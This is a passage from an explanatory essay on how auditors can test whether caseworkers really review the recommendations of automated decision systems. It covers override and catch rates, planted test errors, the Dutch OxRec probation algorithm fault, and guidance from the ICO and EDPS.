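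People are less reliable when they report how often they do something, and managers tend to describe the procedure as written. The ICO met this problem in its recruitment study, *Recruitment rewired*, for which more than 30 employers volunteered information between March 2025 and January 2026. Employers who called their software decision support could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when they had many applications.

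The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending three minutes on each of the 9,900 rejections would take 495 hours, so an auditor could reasonably ask for the staff rota to check whether employees had time to review them. The ICO calls its work "not an audit or investigation" and did not examine outcomes, so the study is better evidence of how employers organise hiring than of how many candidates they wrongly rejected.

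An auditor can make interviews more reliable by asking a caseworker to reopen their last five refusals and explain each one from the file. A caseworker who made the decisions should usually be able to find the reasons for them.

### Override rate and catch rate

Two measures help to turn the logs into evidence about who decides:

- The *override rate* is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations.
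- The *catch rate* is the number of wrong recommendations that staff correct divided by the number of all wrong recommendations.

In an invented example, a benefit program makes 10,000 recommendations in a year, and 500 are wrong. Caseworkers override 100 of them, including 60 that are wrong and 40 that are right. The override rate is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The catch rate, which is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override, is 60 out of 500, or 12%.

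The caseworkers miss 440 errors and add 40 of their own, so the office ends the year with 480 wrong decisions instead of the 500 it would have had without review. The review took 600 staff hours, or 3.6 minutes per case. If it takes ten minutes to read a file properly, staff could have done so for at most 3,600 of the 10,000 files. They may also have divided their time unevenly. Half an hour on each of 1,000 files would leave 40 seconds for each of the others.

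An auditor who looked only at the override rate would have missed all of this. The table compares the example with two other invented offices that have the same override rate.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Overrides | Errors caught | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 500 | 100 | 60 | 1% | 12% | 480 |
| Accurate program, careful staff | 100 | 100 | 95 | 1% | 95% | 10 |
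| Staff who override at random to look independent | 500 | 100 | 5 | 1% | 1% | 590 |

The reason is that the override rate mixes three unknown quantities:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × catch rate) + (share that are right × share of right ones overturned)

In the example, this is 5% × 12% plus 95% × 0.42%, or 0.6% plus 0.4%, for a total of about 1%. A careful office with an accurate program gets the same total from a lower share of errors and a higher catch rate. An auditor who knows only the total cannot calculate the catch rate.

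Regulators have sometimes allowed for the possibility that a careful reviewer often agrees with the software because it works well. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who both routinely agreed with the software and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output. A high override rate is also a concern, because in the EDPS's view, a system that needs frequent intervention to work correctly should not be used until someone has fixed it.

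### Planting errors

To calculate a catch rate, the auditor has to know which recommendations were wrong. Experts could recheck a random sample of old cases, but errors are rare, so they would spend most of their time on correct recommendations. In the example, a sample of 400 files would contain about 20 wrong recommendations, too few for a useful estimate. Finding 200 would take about 4,000 files. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 1,300 hours, over twice the time the office spent on the original review.

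Planting errors takes less time. The auditor invents 200 claims, each with a wrong recommendation, and mixes them into the caseworkers' normal queue. In one, the program recommends refusal because the claimant left work in March, but a letter in the file gives the date as June. Caseworkers can review all 200 in about 12 hours at their usual pace.

Suppose staff correct 24 of the 200, which gives an estimated catch rate of 12%. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is:

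1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045

The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, so the true catch rate for errors of this kind probably lies between 7.5% and 16.5%. With 50 planted errors the margin would be about 9 points, and an auditor would need 800 to halve the original margin. But even the rough result is enough to reject the claim that staff catch most mistakes.

The margin of error accounts only for chance and assumes that the cases are independent. If one caseworker out of ten made most of the 24 corrections, the estimate for the office is less certain than the margin suggests. A larger problem is that the planted errors may not resemble real ones. An auditor who plants only contradictory dates will learn little about how staff handle a subtle mistake in the program's reading of a medical report.

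Varying how visible the errors are helps the auditor see why caseworkers miss them. Caseworkers who miss a date printed in large type on the first page have probably not opened the file. Those who notice the date but miss subtler errors are reading the files but lack the time, training or information to judge them. The auditor should also plant claims with correct recommendations, because a caseworker who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%.

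This test comes closest to showing whether the caseworker would have chosen differently if the file had supported the claim, which an auditor can't tell from logs. It covers only the staff, cases and working conditions of the test period.

The EDPS checklist recommends regularly planting anomalies to test the people who supervise automated decisions, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. Airport security has used this method for years. EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. EDPS limits this to tests that do not harm the people affected or the operators' performance. In a benefit office, that means using invented claimants and blocking the letters and payments their cases would trigger.

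The ICO's toolkit lists "mystery shopping" as an option, in which a tester supplies deliberately misleading information when a reviewer disagrees with the software. The description is brief, but the exercise presumably tests whether reviewers stick to a sound objection under pressure. A catch rate could miss reviewers who back down if the office counted an error as caught as soon as someone questioned it.

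There is no official pass mark. EDPS suggests error detection and override frequency as indicators without setting targets, and ICO leaves each organisation to document its own accuracy targets and tolerances. A fair benchmark is the same staff's performance without the program, which EDPS also recommends testing from time to time. If caseworkers notice the wrong leaving date in 70% of files when they see no recommendation, but in only 12% when the program recommends refusal, the recommendation is replacing their judgement. If the rate is 12% either way, the program is not causing them to miss the error.

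A poor result does not automatically change the legal grade. Kazakhstan's low grade depends on a system's intended use, and a caseworker who misses errors may still make the final choice. EDPS recommends that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, organisations presume the decisions are automated and oversee the system as if it acted alone. EDPS states that its paper offers no legal interpretation, but an auditor could adopt the same presumption and leave the system's owner to show otherwise.

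### An accidental test in the Netherlands

Real faults that are discovered later can serve the same purpose as planted errors. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, the Dutch justice inspectorate, examined the use of algorithms at the country's three probation organisations, which advise prosecutors and judges. One of them, an algorithm called OxRec, estimates the risk of reoffending. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that since 2018 OxRec had applied the formula for convicted people to suspects and vice versa. It also left out serious psychological problems. The probation service used OxRec in about 44,000 cases a year.

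The inspectorate calculated that the swap had made the risk estimate wrong in about a quarter of the service's advice, according to Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*. DutchNews.nl gives the system's error rate as 20%, which may be a different measure. In most cases the estimated risk was too low.

In a December 2025 letter, the justice ministry's Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen (2025) passed on the service's view that the algorithms were not decisive and that staff used the result as a "mirror" to test their own professional judgement. If they worked that way, a formula that was wrong so often should have contradicted them thousands of times a year. Either they changed their minds to match the score, or they disagreed with it and nobody investigated why.

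An auditor could check whether staff relied on the score or used their own judgement by recalculating old scores with the correct formulas and examining the cases where the risk category changes. If the original advice followed the wrong score in nearly all of these cases, staff were relying on it, but if the advice usually matched the correct score, they were exercising judgement and the system did little harm. The auditor would need a record of each officer's first assessment, because the officer may have independently agreed with the wrong score. The service has stopped using the system, but the old files would still be informative.

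Most official audits have a broader scope. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covers both software that helps send traffic fines to the right address and software that makes some decisions automatically, such as awarding housing benefit. Meeting basic requirements for data, privacy and access is valuable, but it would not show whether a caseworker notices a wrong refusal.

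### Missing logs and uncertain answers

Many systems keep only the final outcome. If the software overwrites "recommend refusal" with "granted", nobody can count overrides from the records. An auditor can sometimes recover the recommendation by running the old data through the version of the program in use at the time, if the office kept both. Otherwise the office has to start logging recommendations and wait a few months. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, treats auditability as a separate risk area. On that approach, a missing log is a defect even if nobody has found a wrong decision. It should also count against an owner who claims a low grade, since the owner chose what to record.

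Cases with no known right answer are harder to test. An auditor can plant a wrong leaving date, but this method doesn't work for judging whether the woman had a good reason to leave her job. Testing only factual errors would measure only the easier part of the caseworker's task.

Independent double review can partly show an auditor who decides. EDPS describes a version of the "four-eyes principle" in which two people assess the same case without seeing each other's answers. An auditor could also hide the program's recommendation from both. Suppose two caseworkers agree on 80% of difficult claims when the recommendation is hidden, but each gives the program's answer on 99% once they can see it. The gap suggests that the program is deciding many cases on which reasonable people would differ. It does not show that the program is wrong, but the auditor does not need to know that to judge who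 decides.

### Staff who expect a test

Caseworkers who know that an audit is under way will read more carefully, so the catch rate in an announced test will be higher than usual. A rate of 12% in such a test is therefore strong evidence that caseworkers miss most errors in their normal work, but a rate of 80% is much weaker evidence that they normally catch them.

Staff may reasonably object to hidden tests that could affect their jobs, so complete secrecy is hard to defend. An office could do as airports do and tell staff that planted cases appear throughout the year, without saying when. The auditor can then compare how long staff spend on planted and real claims. If they spend twice as long on the planted ones, they have probably learned to recognise them, perhaps because the invented claimants all have similar addresses.

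The test can also change the behavior it measures. According to EDPS, people become less vigilant when errors are rare. Adding 200 planted errors to the 10,000 claims in the example raises the share of wrong recommendations from 5% to about 7%, which is unlikely to matter much. If the program made only ten mistakes a year, the same test would multiply the number of errors by 21 and could keep staff unusually alert. Spreading the planted errors over several years would reduce this effect, but the office would wait longer for an answer.

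How managers use the results also matters. The EDPS wants failures to lead to a review of the whole system, not a search for scapegoats. If an office disciplines caseworkers who miss planted errors, they have a reason to override any recommendation they doubt. The catch rate will then rise, but so will the number of correct recommendations they reject.

### Vendor secrecy and changing systems

Most of this audit does not require the source code, which a supplier may refuse to reveal. The auditor needs to see what goes in, what the program recommends and what happens next. Secrecy becomes a serious obstacle when the supplier also controls the logs or the test accounts, or will not say which version was running on a given day. An agency can avoid this by requiring access for auditors in the purchase contract.

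An auditor would need to check how an organisation uses a tool as well as inspecting the supplier. The ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report* was based on consensual audits of developers and providers. The ICO noted at the time that many providers did not design or market their tools to make recruitment decisions, but its later work with employers suggested that some employers were using them that way anyway.

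An audit result also goes out of date. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that more than a third of the systems public bodies reported were still experimental. A caseworker in a pilot may check every recommendation, partly to find out whether the program works. After the pilot, the same person may check fewer, because they may have ten times as many cases and a year's experience of the program usually being right. The Court of Audit found that public bodies had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, so they may be slow to report such a change.

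EDPS recommends reassessing human oversight whenever the system is updated, because new software can make old training obsolete. An auditor should also reassess it after changes that leave the software untouched, such as staff cuts, higher targets, a new batch-approval button or a different threshold for refusing claims. Repeating the permissions test after each change would take a few hours. If the time per case has fallen sharply, the auditor could then run a smaller round of planted errors, since caseworkers who used to make the decisions may have begun simply approving the system's output.
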